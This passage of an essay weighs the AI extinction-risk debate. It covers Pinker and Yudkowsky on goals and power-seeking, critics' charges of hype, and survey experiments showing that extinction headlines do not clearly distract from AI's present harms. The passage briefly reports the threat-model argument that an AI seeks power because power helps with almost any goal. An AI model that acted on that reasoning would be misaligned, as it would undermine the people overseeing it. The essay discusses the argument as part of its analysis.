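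In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI risk, argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't include any particular goal, so a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. Yudkowsky relies on a very similar idea, the orthogonality thesis. They draw opposite conclusions because Pinker thinks machines will want only what engineers ask for, while Yudkowsky thinks engineers don't know how to specify what they want, and that seeking power is useful for almost any goal. The burning boat supports Yudkowsky's point that goals are hard to specify, though a failure in a game is far less serious than a takeover.

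Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. In autumn 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will become powerful enough to matter on that scale. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over existing jobs without upsetting the basic rules of economics and geopolitics. This is a reason to expect no extinction, and evidence could show that it is wrong, whereas calling the fear religious gives critics no comparable claim to check.

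The accusation of corporate hype is easier to test against behaviour. O'Sullivan thinks company heads cast themselves as the only safe builders of superintelligence, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. He is right that the warnings can attract money. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also warns about AI, sells none, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Andreessen, who has billions invested in technology, profits from the opposite message. A company can also exploit a real danger, as lock makers exploit burglary.

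O'Sullivan concedes that theorists of superintelligence clarified questions about control that later informed more practical safety work. His deeper complaint is that their subject takes attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm tracks.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws people's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.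 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, corrected for the many comparisons the researchers made. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone.

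| What participants rated | Study and scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
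| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people take catastrophe somewhat more seriously. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a drop that just missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so that study is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

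Participants in every group also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause present harms than catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

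Some people who worry about extinction have claimed too much for Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich release, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage.

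O'Sullivan's claim is mainly about institutions, which the experiments did not study. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, so those it holds on one risk can leave less time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between individuals and institutions, and treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

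O'Sullivan offers some evidence that attention seems to have shifted toward extreme risks. President Biden's 2023 order mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce concerned mainly with extreme risks. At Britain's summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. However, an international meeting may reasonably choose dangers that cross borders and leave the rest to national governments.

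Other evidence points the other way. Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the most prominent extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. One funder's grants can't show what would have happened without the warnings. The weakness of American privacy law, which O'Sullivan could cite as neglect, can't show this either, because Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before ChatGPT existed.

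To test O'Sullivan's claim properly, researchers would need to count hearings, regulators' staff and public research money for each kind of harm before and after spring 2023. They would also need to compare countries where extinction warnings were prominent with countries where they were not, and decide how to classify rules that address more than one kind of harm. For example, Clark wants the public to force AI companies to publish economic data, monitor their products for harm to children, and disclose evidence that their systems are misaligned, and a law that did all of this would help both the warehouse worker and the person who fears extinction.
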